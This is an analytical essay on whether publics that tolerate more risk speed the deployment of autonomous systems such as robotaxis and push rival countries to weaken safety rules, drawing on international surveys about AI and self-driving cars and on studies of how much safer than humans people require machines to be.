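# Public Risk Tolerance, Deployment Speed and Safety Competition Between Countries

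## The question and the terms it depends on

Autonomous systems are machines that act without a person directing each step. They include self-driving cars, delivery drones, some weapons and a growing amount of software. Governments decide when many of these systems may operate among the public, and public attitudes toward new technology differ widely between countries. Most people in China tell pollsters that AI will do more good than harm, while most Americans and Australians do not. Since 2025, officials and technology executives have voiced parts of an argument that countries whose publics accept more risk will deploy autonomous systems sooner, and that their lead will push more cautious countries to weaken their own safety rules.

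### Three links

The first step in the argument is that officials write looser rules or issue permits earlier when the public is more tolerant of risk. A country with a tolerant public and strict rules would count against this, as would regulators who tighten or loosen rules without a prior shift in opinion. It also matters which changed first, because people may grow comfortable with driverless cars as a result of their government allowing them on the street.

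Rules in turn shape deployment speed, which means both how soon a system enters ordinary use and how fast its use then grows. A city that licenses ten cars early but never licenses more is fast only by the first measure. The link between rules and speed would look weak if permissive places got the cars late, or strict places got them early, because capital, engineering talent or taxi wages had determined the timing.

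In the last link, one country's deployment speed changes another country's safety rules. The feared result is a race to the bottom, in which governments lower their safety rules because rivals have lower ones, and end up with weaker rules than they would choose together. Evidence against such a race would include cautious governments keeping their rules as a rival pulls ahead, or governments loosening theirs for purely domestic reasons.

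A government that replaces a ban with a licence has relaxed its law, but it may still require the machine to be just as safe. Governments can also respond to a foreign lead without lowering safety standards. The United States, for example, has banned the sale of connected vehicles from Chinese manufacturers, starting in 2027, on national security grounds. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the ban also restricts Chinese driverless-taxi companies and their testing in the United States.

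One link can also hold without the others. If China's lead in some technology came from subsidies, and Europe relaxed its rules in response, the third link would hold even though public attitudes played no part.

### Same crash rate, different answer

Suppose a company asks to run driverless taxis in a city. Ruth and Daniel both believe the crash record, which shows that the cars injure people half as often per mile as human drivers do. Ruth would allow them. Daniel would not, because he wants a machine to be at least five times safer than a person before it shares the road with him. Ruth and Daniel have the same risk perception, which is how large they believe the chance of harm to be, but they differ in risk tolerance, which is how much chance of harm they will accept in return for the benefits.

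Let *h* be the injury rate of human drivers and *m* the machine's injury rate as a given person believes it to be. Let *k* be that person's safety multiple, meaning how many times safer than a human driver the machine must be before the person accepts it. The person accepts the machine when *m* ≤ *h*/*k*. Ruth and Daniel both believe that *m* is *h*/2. Ruth accepts the car because her *k* is 1 and *h*/2 is below *h*, but Daniel rejects it because his *k* is 5 and *h*/2 is above *h*/5.

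This matters for the chain because crash data can change *m* but need not change *k*. If the Chinese and German publics disagree only about how dangerous the cars are, their disagreement should shrink as the cars drive more miles and both publics see the same record. If they differ in how much risk they tolerate, that difference could persist no matter how much data they see.

Three other attitudes often pass for risk tolerance in public debate.

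| Attitude | What it is | A question that would get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk perception | How large people believe the chance of harm is | How often do these cars injure someone, compared with human drivers? |
| Risk tolerance | How much chance of harm people will accept for the benefits | How safe must the cars be before you would allow them here? |
| Trust | Confidence that companies and regulators are competent and honest | Would the operator report a crash truthfully? |
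| Expected benefit | What people think they stand to gain | Would the service save you time or money? |
| General optimism | A sense that the economy, or life as a whole, is heading somewhere good | Will you be better off in ten years? |

These five attitudes all interact. If Daniel suspected the company of hiding crashes, his *m* would go up. If Ruth were blind, she would have more to gain from the service and might accept a car she would otherwise refuse. A fair comparison of tolerance between two countries therefore has to hold the benefit fixed. The statistic officials like to quote, which records whether people think AI brings more good than harm, doesn't do this, and all five attitudes can affect the answer. Daniel could say "more good than harm" and still vote against the permit. A conjoint experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. In this kind of survey, people choose between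 policies whose features, such as crash rate or price, vary at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature.

Commentators rarely cite risk tolerance when they explain Chinese optimism about AI. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) suggests practical benefits in daily life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Xinhua is a state news agency with an obvious interest in the answer, but its point about legal safeguards fits the chain poorly, because it suggests that rules increase optimism rather than that optimism weakens rules. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, starts with job prospects and the economic outlook. A writer in the magazine Asterisk is more cautious, noting that optimism and fear can look the same from outside among people who lived through the mass layoffs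 of the 1990s.

Pessimism about AI doesn't necessarily mean low tolerance for risk. Australians rank last among 47 countries in believing that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, yet they took up smartphones and contactless payment faster than almost anyone. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, delivered in June 2026 as Australia's assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton attributed the gap to a feeling that the profits go offshore while the harm to jobs, privacy and power bills stays at home. That complaint is about who benefits, so it is weak evidence of how much danger Australians would accept from AI that served them well.

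### Why self-driving cars are the main test case

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Levels 0 and 1 cover cars with warnings or a single aid, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the driver may attend to something else but must take over on request. Level 4 needs no driver under set conditions, such as a mapped district in tolerable weather, and Level 5 would work without those limits. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries passengers, usually for a fare.

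A customer can buy a Level 2 car once the model meets ordinary vehicle standards, but a robotaxi company needs government permission to run a particular service in a particular place. The permit typically limits where the cars may drive, at what speeds and in what weather, and the authority that issued it can suspend it. Permission often comes in stages. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, while the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

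Licence counts from different countries need careful reading for this reason. Li (2025), in *How China's robotaxis jumped to top of ranks worldwide*, reports that Chinese authorities had issued 16,000 test licences for autonomous vehicles by August 2024 and opened more than 32,000 km of road. But a test car may still have a person at the wheel, so the figure is not a count of robotaxis in service. In a permit freeze, a government temporarily stops issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, but cars that are already licensed may keep running.

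This paperwork shows when governments made their decisions, which helps anyone testing the chain. The cars are autonomous, they can kill, and people see them on the street, so the public has something definite to react to. Because humans drive everywhere, the cars can also be compared with human drivers, a kind of benchmark that most AI systems lack.

People in the industry often say that deployment is held back mainly by regulation and public acceptance. Fortune (2025) quotes Kerry Xu, who runs the Singapore business of the Chinese robotaxi company WeRide, telling a conference in July 2025 that the technology was "clearly mature enough to scale" and that the remaining work lay with government and public acceptance. Xu has a commercial interest in saying this. If Xu is wrong, and the cars still struggle with heavy rain or unfamiliar streets, then differences in deployment speed between countries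 may be due to engineering and be wrongly attributed to public attitudes.

### Where frontier AI models differ

Frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, fit the chain less neatly. A government that licenses robotaxis too early endangers mostly people on its own roads, but a model developed in one country can be used in others, especially when its developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download and run. American regulators have no direct control over a Chinese lab's decision to release a model's weights, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), an article about one such Chinese model.

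The harms are also harder to count. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP, names four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems their operators cannot control. Counting engineered pandemics gives no warning of the first one, and manipulation that affects millions of people slightly may never be recorded as an accident. Car regulators can license a small fleet and count its crashes before deciding about a larger one. For frontier models, governments rely on testing before release. Charlton argued in *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, that governments must respond to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence" because certainty may come too late.

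So evidence from cars applies best to the first two links and could mislead on the third. A country that is cautious about robotaxis can wait and learn from crashes elsewhere, and Europe already does some of this. In S&P Global's 2025 *Q&A with Horizon Robotics*, Lei Wang, an executive at Horizon, a Chinese maker of driving chips and software, says Europeans are closely watching China's progress in assisted driving and learning from it. Waiting protects a country much less against an AI model that anyone can download. That weakens the case for strict rules at home and strengthens the case for an agreement with the rival country. According to the GCSP commentary, the US Treasury secretary announced plans in May 2026 for a protocol with Beijing to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

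### Who makes the argument

Wang also comes closest to stating the first half of the chain in terms of risk. Wang told S&P Global that Chinese consumers are very enthusiastic about new features and have "a higher tolerance for innovation and risk", whereas Europe puts more weight on safety. Wang offered no data, and the remark was about customers for driving features. People who accept a risk in a car they buy may not accept other people's driverless cars in their neighborhood.

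Most other versions are about optimism. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a Washington think-tank event on 3 December, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, guessed that 80 percent of Chinese would expect more good than harm from AI and that the proportions would be reversed among Americans. He concluded that America must not fall behind in using AI, because "whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution." Nvidia sells the chips on which much of that use would run. Huang's guess about Americans was too gloomy, going by the Stanford figures that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, quoted seven weeks later. In those figures, 83 percent of Chinese and 39 percent of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

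Sacks gave the fullest version at Davos on 21 January 2026. According to Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, he observed that optimism about AI is much lower in Western countries, feared a "fit of pessimism", and worried that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the race. His version includes attitudes, rules and a foreign rival, but in Bove's account the pessimism stems from an overregulatory approach, whereas in the chain the regulation stems from the pessimism.

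Later in the year Sacks dropped public opinion and argued only from the rival's speed. In June he said that an "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make the United States lose the race because it was only six to nine months ahead, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. By July his example was Kimi K3. Axios reads his post as a reply to the AI company Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks's objection was that America would be creating approval requirements that Beijing would never adopt. Here the third link appears as advocacy, which shows that a rival's progress can be used as an argument against a safety rule, but not that the argument wins.

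Some statements that sound similar are about governments rather than the public. In his Paris speech of 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance complained of "too risk averse" responses at conferences on new technology (transcript in Roll Call, 2025). Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) describes styles of regulation when it contrasts a risk-tolerant American model with a risk-averse European one. The distinction matters because the United States has combined a pessimistic public with a federal government keen to deregulate, which is already a problem for the first link.

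The opposing view is that rules build trust and trust speeds adoption. Charlton, its most persistent advocate in office, told the Sydney forum that a country whose citizens distrust AI cannot win the race for it, and that the trade-off between regulation and innovation is smaller than it looks. Two months earlier, in *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, Charlton had denied that safety and adoption trade off at all. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, similarly suggested in September that AI may eventually need layers of safeguards like those of civil aviation before people feel confident using it (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

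Ministers state this more confidently than the evidence supports. An article published by Global Government Forum cites a 2024 British survey by two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 72 percent of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But people who feel more comfortable with AI may not use it more. The main example in Charlton's June speech was the American backlash against data centres, where local opposition had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. This is decent evidence that a distrustful public can slow an industry down, but because the residents were angry about electricity bills and water, it is much weaker evidence that safety rules would have won the public over.

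Still, if Charlton is right about even part of this, strict rules would raise deployment speed by making people willing to use the product, and a cautious country that fell behind would have a reason to keep its rules strict. Wang holds something like both views, crediting Chinese consumers with more tolerance for risk and, in the same interview, calling Europe's high regulatory standards a long-term competitive advantage for any company that meets them.

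## What surveys show about national attitudes to AI and self-driving cars

Most of the national figures on AI optimism that politicians and executives quote come from one poll, the AI Monitor, which the research company Ipsos runs every year. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearbook from Stanford University's AI institute, charts the Ipsos results country by country. People who cite Stanford are therefore often citing the same survey as people who cite Ipsos, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

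For the 2026 edition of its AI survey, Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, according to Malay Mail (2026). In China, 85 percent of respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, as did 80 percent in India, compared with 38 percent in the United States, 37 percent in Germany and 34 percent in Canada. The average across all countries was 55 percent.

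### Excited and nervous at once

Ipsos also asks people whether these products make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. In India, 79 percent said excited and 63 percent said nervous. Those shares add up to 142 percent, so at least 42 percent of Indian respondents must have said both. In Japan, the shares were 47 and 31 percent, so at least 22 percent said neither. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that, in the sample as a whole, many of the people who are excited are also nervous.

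So people in India do have some fears about AI, and Japan's lack of excitement about it doesn't come from fear. Attitudes to self-driving cars can also be mixed. In *The benefits of autonomous driving are increasingly being seen*, a 2020 study by the car-parts supplier Continental, more than half of respondents in Germany, France and the United States called self-driving cars useful but also a little scary. Officials who answer to a public like that have reason both to issue permits early and to attach strict conditions to them.

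The Indian and Japanese numbers could also reflect how people answer surveys. If Indians tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, while Japanese respondents tend to avoid committing themselves, India would score high on both excitement and nervousness and Japan low on both, even if the two publics felt the same. Subtracting nervousness from excitement removes any habit that shifts both answers equally. The two countries differ by 32 points in excitement, but after this subtraction both score 16.

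### From AI in general to a driverless car

In late November and early December 2025, Ipsos surveyed 23,722 adults in 31 countries for its Mobility Report (2026), asking whether they would feel safe riding in a self-driving car. On average, 36 percent agreed that they would and 36 percent disagreed. Ipsos ranks the countries by the difference between those two shares, with Thailand first at +58 and France last at −37. India scored +47, China +39 and Japan −4. Germany (−21), the United States (−25) and Britain (−28) are too close to rank, since Ipsos gives a margin of 3.5 points either way for each percentage in samples of this size.

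The same public can look much more uneasy when a survey offers different answer options. In February 2026, 71 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car and 23 percent said they would be at least somewhat comfortable, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). The difference of −48 points is almost twice the deficit Ipsos had found a few months earlier. Ipsos lets people say that they neither agree nor disagree, while Pew's scale has no neutral point. Comparing Pew's figure for Americans with Ipsos's figure for Chinese respondents would therefore overstate the gap between the two countries. Pew also found that people who had ridden in a driverless car were more comfortable with the idea, but people who are already comfortable with it are more likely to book a ride.

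An older poll, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), has the widest coverage. Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories for the foundation, a British safety charity. It asked them to imagine that cars could drive themselves within a few years, and then whether they would "feel safe being driven in a car without a human driver". Worldwide, 27 percent said yes and 65 percent said no, and in every country more people said no than yes. Denmark had the highest share who would feel safe, at 45 percent, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan at 44 percent, then Italy, Spain, Kyrgyzstan and Sweden.

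In 2021, China, the United States, Germany and Japan all missed the top ten, where the lowest score was 38 percent, so none of them scored higher than that. CAR magazine gives the British figure as 31 percent, so the Chinese were at most about seven points more likely than the British to say they would feel safe. Four years later, the two countries were 67 points apart on Ipsos's net score, which counts both agreement and disagreement.

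Some countries ranked very differently from one survey to the other. Sweden was seventh of 121 countries in the Gallup interviews but sixth from the bottom of 31 in the Ipsos ones. Indonesia moved further, in the opposite direction. It was among the five most fearful countries in 2021, when 86 percent said they would not feel safe in self-driving cars, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe in self-driving cars*. By late 2025 it was level with China.

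| Country | AI has more benefits than drawbacks, 2026 (% agreeing) | AI will mostly help people in this country, 2021 (%) | Safe in a self-driving car, late 2025 (% agreeing minus % disagreeing) | Safe in a driverless car, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85 | 56 | +39 | 38 or less |
| United States | 38 | 32 | −25 | 38 or less |
| Germany | 37 | 59 | −21 | 38 or less |
| Japan | – | 62 | −4 | 38 or less |
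| Britain | – | – | −28 | 31 |
| Sweden | – | 58 | −32 | 40 |
| Indonesia | – | – | +38 | 8 |

Germany's two AI figures are the hardest in the table to reconcile. In 2021 Germans were slightly more likely than the Chinese to expect AI to help people in their country, but in 2026 they were less than half as likely as the Chinese to see more benefits than drawbacks. German opinion may have soured, but Stanford HAI notes that agreement about AI's benefits rose in many countries between 2022 and 2025, so Germans would have had to move in the opposite direction. The wording of the two questions also differed. Gallup asked about the next 20 years and described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own. Ipsos asked about products and services, which by 2026 meant chatbots that most respondents could have tried.

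One result in the 2021 data also seems inconsistent with the acceptance rule *m* ≤ *h*/*k*. Under the rule, people who think human drivers are dangerous, and so have a high *h*, should be easier to satisfy with a machine. Yet only 24 percent of people who were very worried about road crashes would have felt safe in a driverless car, compared with 30 percent of those who weren't worried, as Lloyd's Register Foundation reports. The six-point difference is small, but it suggests that many respondents were reporting a general unease about cars rather than comparing two kinds of driver.

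### Trust and democracy

People in emerging economies were more likely to trust AI systems than people in advanced ones (57 percent versus 39 percent) in an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran between November 2024 and January 2025. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age and education. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) identifies Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia as exceptions, with advanced economies but relatively high trust.

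Gillespie and colleagues also found that concern about harm hardly varies between countries. Four in five respondents worried about outcomes such as lost privacy, cyberattacks and misinformation. Countries differed in the benefits people expected and reported. The team suggests that AI has more to offer people in emerging economies, who see it as a way to speed up economic progress. If so, much of the national gap in attitudes comes from expected benefit, while the argument about risk-tolerant countries requires a gap in willingness to accept risk.

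*Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper by the economists Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), compares each country's average answers in the Melbourne data with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. It uses three measures of attitudes to AI. Acceptance is a single question about whether respondents approve of AI's use. Trustworthiness combines nine items about whether AI systems have qualities such as accuracy and safety. Trust combines seven items about willingness to rely on AI output or share information with AI systems.

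More democratic countries scored lower on all three attitudes. The economists then controlled for the share of women, average age, education and income per person, and for AI literacy, measured by people's self-reported AI knowledge, skill and training. The coefficients below are the change in each attitude for a one-point increase in the democracy score.

| Attitude | No controls, 47 countries | All controls, 47 countries | All controls, without China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt |
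|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | −0.133 | −0.046 | −0.068 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.068 | −0.098 |
| Trust | −0.179 | −0.044 (not significant) | −0.076 (significant only at the 10% level) |

With all controls, moving five points up the democracy index, roughly from a hybrid regime to a full democracy, goes with a modest drop of 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The abstract describes a link with all three attitudes that persists after controls, but the evidence for trust is weak, since that result could easily be chance in the full model. The links with acceptance and trustworthiness remained when the economists replaced the 2024 index with the 2017 one, which predates the AI boom, and when they used democracy scores from two other organisations.

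Forty-seven countries is a small sample for a model with eleven explanatory variables. The AI-literacy controls are also a problem because people report their own skill. Where respondents tend to agree with most statements, they will claim both high skill and high trust, so these controls may remove the effect of that habit along with the effect of real knowledge. The analysis also compares countries at a single point in time, so it can't show that living under a particular regime causes people to accept AI. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions demand fewer explanations, or that deference to authority carries over to machines. Income, growth and expected benefit remain plausible alternative explanations, though the economists find that democracy scores account for 35 to 40 percent of the extra acceptance in emerging economies before other controls are added.

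If the association is real, the most accepting publics tend to live under governments that depend least on public opinion. That would complicate the first step of the argument, that public attitudes shape rules.

### What can distort the comparison

Ipsos says that its samples in China, Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and several other countries are more urban, more educated or richer than the population, and that readers should take them as the views of its "connected" part. Its Indian sample for the Mobility Report is entirely urban. Such samples may overstate how favorably a country views these technologies. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 44 percent of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28 percent of those without. On driverless cars, the gap between these groups was about ten points at every level of education.

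Those gaps are too small to explain China's 47-point lead over the United States. About 27 percent of people in Eastern Asia hadn't used the internet in the month before the 2021 poll. If the offline minority in China were 16 points less positive than everyone else, leaving them out would raise the national figure by only about four points. Over-representing educated city dwellers would raise it somewhat more. A ten-point internet effect also can't account for Indonesia, where the share who would feel safe went from 8 percent in one poll to at least 38 percent in the other. A change that size probably has several causes, including the wording, the four years between the polls and an Ipsos sample of only 500.

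Differences in how people answer surveys may distort comparisons between countries. When Ipsos asked about stricter traffic laws, 43 percent of Japanese respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree", against an average of 23 percent. Japan's near-zero score on self-driving cars may partly reflect the same reluctance to pick a side. Respondents in some other countries may be more inclined to agree. Support for cycle lanes was highest in Indonesia, China and South Africa, at 81 percent, compared with 75 percent in the Netherlands, a country known for cycling.

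Other survey items, unrelated to AI, allow a rough check on this. Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to agree with giving pedestrians priority in shopping areas (by 10 points), with cycle lanes (by 21) and with congestion charges (by 26). Some of that difference must be real, because Americans depend heavily on their cars. But even if all of it came from a habit of saying yes, subtracting the largest gap, and four more points for the online panel, from the 47-point difference in AI optimism would still leave 17 points. The same habit would distort the net scores on self-driving cars more, because each person who switches from disagreeing to agreeing both lowers the number who disagree and raises the number who agree.

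How cautiously people answer surveys under authoritarian rule is harder to measure. Pollsters do face restrictions: in 2021 Gallup was unable to ask its questions about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. This doesn't show that people there adjust their answers about AI, although enthusiasm for a technology the state promotes is presumably the safe answer.

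Three pieces of evidence suggest that respondents' caution about voicing their views doesn't fully explain the pattern. In the democracy paper, the fully controlled coefficients grew when the economists dropped China and three other authoritarian states, so those four countries can't have created the pattern. The economists also cite a survey by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European democracies, in which people in flawed democracies were more positive about AI than people in full ones. In the 2021 poll, 56 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to mostly help, 13 percent expected it to mostly harm, and 28 percent had no opinion or didn't know. Among Americans, 32 percent expected it to mostly help and 34 percent expected it to mostly harm. Even if all the Chinese respondents who gave no opinion or didn't know had secretly expected harm, the optimists would still have led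 by 56 to 41, though this calculation doesn't account for people who professed an enthusiasm they didn't feel.

People also misread these polls when they treat a question about benefits as a question about risk. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but very useful will still agree that it has more benefits than drawbacks. The question "Would you feel safe?" is more closely related to risk, but people may answer no either because they think the risk is high or because they tolerate little risk. Separating these two reasons requires other methods, such as asking people directly for their safety multiple or conducting a conjoint experiment like the one researchers ran in seven countries.

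### Which differences survive

The difference in AI optimism between China and the United States holds up despite all of this. Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot* reports that in 2019 only 9.4 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI would mostly harm their country, the lowest share of 142 countries, compared with 47.7 percent of Americans. The 2021 poll and the 2026 Ipsos survey also found more optimism in China. The 2019 and 2021 polls made people choose between help and harm, so a habit of agreeing with survey statements should not affect the answers. The real gap may be well short of 47 points, but it seems unlikely to be zero.

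The Chinese probably also feel safer in self-driving cars than Americans, Germans, the British or the French do, but the evidence on how much safer is poor. The World Economic Forum (2020) reported that Chinese respondents to surveys by the consultancy Deloitte trusted these cars more than people in five other countries, "by a large margin", though Chinese concern rose again in 2020. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* reports the largest gap, with 70 percent of Chinese willing to get in, but the carmaker XPeng commissioned that survey, so it deserves little weight. The 2021 poll, by contrast, found a Chinese lead over Britain of seven points at most. Ipsos's online panel may exaggerate Chinese comfort, or the Chinese may have warmed to the cars after 2021 as their government allowed more of them onto the road. In the second case, rules were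 changing attitudes, which is the reverse of the first link in the chain.

The surveys don't show a general divide between a bold Asia and a cautious West. South Korea (+9) and Japan (−4) are closer to Spain (−5) than to Thailand (+58), and in 2021 four of the ten countries where people were most comfortable with driverless cars were in Europe. Rankings among Western countries are too unstable to show whether Germans or Americans are more cautious.

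These polls give little support to Wang's remark about a Chinese tolerance for risk. They are consistent with a public that expects more from AI and feels safer around self-driving cars, but none of them measured whether people would accept the cars if they turned out to be more dangerous.

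## How safe a machine must be before people accept it

Asking people directly for their safety multiple doesn't work very well. Someone who wants a driverless car to be "ten times safer" may not know how safe ordinary cars are, and may only mean "much safer". In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) randomly split 499 people in China into two groups and asked one about deaths in human-driven traffic and the other about deaths in self-driving traffic. They calculated the multiple from the difference in the groups' answers, so no one had to compare the two kinds of traffic.

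### Two curves and a ratio

Interviewers approached people in public places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations. Respondents first read how many people die on the roads worldwide, in China and in the United States. The self-driving group also read a description of the cars and of a future in which they do all daily transport. Everyone then rated eight death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people down to one per 10 million, on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers counted the top two ratings as acceptance.

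Acceptance falls as deaths become more common, and it falls in nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the death rate. If *Y* is the share of a group that accepts a risk and *X* is the yearly chance of death, then

*Y* = *a* − *b* ln *X*

where each group has its own *a* and *b*. Solving for *X* gives the risk that a chosen share of the group would accept:

*X* = exp((*a* − *Y*)/*b*)

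The safety multiple at that share is the *X* for human-driven cars divided by the *X* for self-driving cars.

*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent, 2020) repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans. The fitted lines for fatal crashes were *Y* = −0.891 − 0.121 ln *X* for human drivers and *Y* = −0.752 − 0.096 ln *X* for self-driving cars. At *Y* = 0.5, ln *X* is about −11.50 on the first line and −13.04 on the second. So half of the respondents would accept about 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers but only 2.2 from self-driving cars, a multiple of about 4.6. The table shows how this multiple changes with the share of people who must find the risk acceptable.

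| Share accepting | Korea: human-driven (deaths per million people a year) | Korea: self-driving | Korea: multiple | China: human-driven | China: self-driving | China: multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53 | 18 | 3.0 | 27 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 23 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 0.79 | 5.7 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 0.28 | 7.0 | 0.17 | 0.030 | 5.6 |
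| 80% | 0.86 | 0.098 | 8.7 | 0.048 | 0.0075 | 6.4 |

The often-quoted finding that self-driving cars must be "four to five times as safe" summarises these columns, which average 5.5 for Korea and 4.7 for China. A car four times as safe causes a quarter of the deaths, which is why a 2018 press account carried the headline *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent*. The multiples for lesser harms were mostly lower, averaging 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China for injuries, and 3.5 in both countries for property damage.

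The Chinese column is less reliable at 70 and 80 percent acceptance. The self-driving figures there are below one death per 10 million people, the lowest risk on the questionnaire, so they are extrapolated. Without those two rows, the Chinese average drops to about 4.

A deeper problem with the method is that people respond only weakly to differences between small numbers. At one death per million people, the fitted lines put Chinese acceptance at 56 percent for human-driven cars and 46 percent for self-driving ones, a gap of only ten points. But cutting self-driving deaths tenfold raises acceptance by just 17 points, so closing the gap takes a fourfold cut. A public that slightly disliked machines and ignored the numbers would appear to demand that machines be enormously safer. Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers, and their "four to five" is better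 read as a rough estimate than as a threshold that any individual has in mind.

### Fear, trust and disbelief

The other three studies by Liu, Wang and Vincent used a simpler question. In the second, 292 students at a Chinese university imagined taking a taxi. Half read that it had a human driver and half that it drove itself, and both groups were told that the driving was as safe as the average for all human drivers. They rated their fear and dread, their trust in the driving, and how acceptable they found the risk of the trip. The third study put these questions to 273 Korean students and added one about willingness to ride. In the fourth, another 120 Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver.

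| Average rating, 1 to 10 | China: human driver | China: self-driving, equally safe | Korea: human driver | Korea: self-driving, equally safe | Korea: self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.96 | 6.31 | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 5.44 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | – | – | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

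The researchers estimated how much of each gap between human and machine was due to trust and how much to fear. Lower trust explained a good part of the lower acceptance of risk in both countries (0.48 of a 0.73-point gap in China and 0.22 of 0.56 in Korea), while fear had no reliable effect on it. For willingness to ride, however, fear explained about three times as much of the gap as trust did.

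Fear seems to keep people out of self-driving cars without making them any less willing to accept the risk. This makes it hard to infer risk tolerance from opinion polls, because the Ipsos and Gallup questions about feeling safe probably pick up a good deal of fear.

Low trust may also explain part of the multiple. These students had just read that the machine was exactly as safe as an average driver, and they still trusted its driving less. Perhaps they didn't believe the claim and assumed an injury rate *m* higher than the stated one. If so, some of the apparent fourfold demand reflects doubt about the claim rather than a true *k*, and a better crash record, honestly reported, could shrink the demand. Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* mentions a field experiment in which Liu and colleagues gave 300 people a ride in a partly automated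 car. The riders' trust rose and their negative feelings fell. If rides generally have this effect, early deployment could make a public look more tolerant.

The fourth study is weaker evidence for the multiple than it seems. Students accepted the risk from a machine five times as safe as a human driver almost exactly as much as the risk from the human driver, and the researchers take this as confirmation. But they compared the new students with the human-driver group from the third study instead of assigning everyone at random, and they tested no other multiple. A machine twice as safe might have closed the gap too, since it was only about half a point at the start.

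### American drivers

The nearest American evidence measures willingness to ride in a self-driving car. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel. Respondents used a slider to show what percentage of an average driver's accidents the car would have to avoid before they would take a ride-hailing trip in it. Only 11 percent would ride in a car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. When the driver was 75 or 90 percent safer than average, Americans were significantly less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human.

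Avoiding a share *r* of accidents makes a machine 1/(1 − *r*) times as safe, so avoiding 75 percent makes it 4 times as safe and avoiding 90 percent makes it 10 times as safe. Converting the American answers this way would be risky because Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people misread the slider as a ranking, where 75 means "safer than 75 percent of drivers". Their next two studies explicitly used rankings, which can't be converted this way.

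The survey suggests that one reason people demand so much of machines is that they rate their own driving highly. The median respondent said that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did. This implies that they consider themselves about three times as safe as the average driver, so they would see no safety gain from a car that was only twice as safe as average. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, argues on these grounds that "safer than a human driver" is too low a bar for most motorists.

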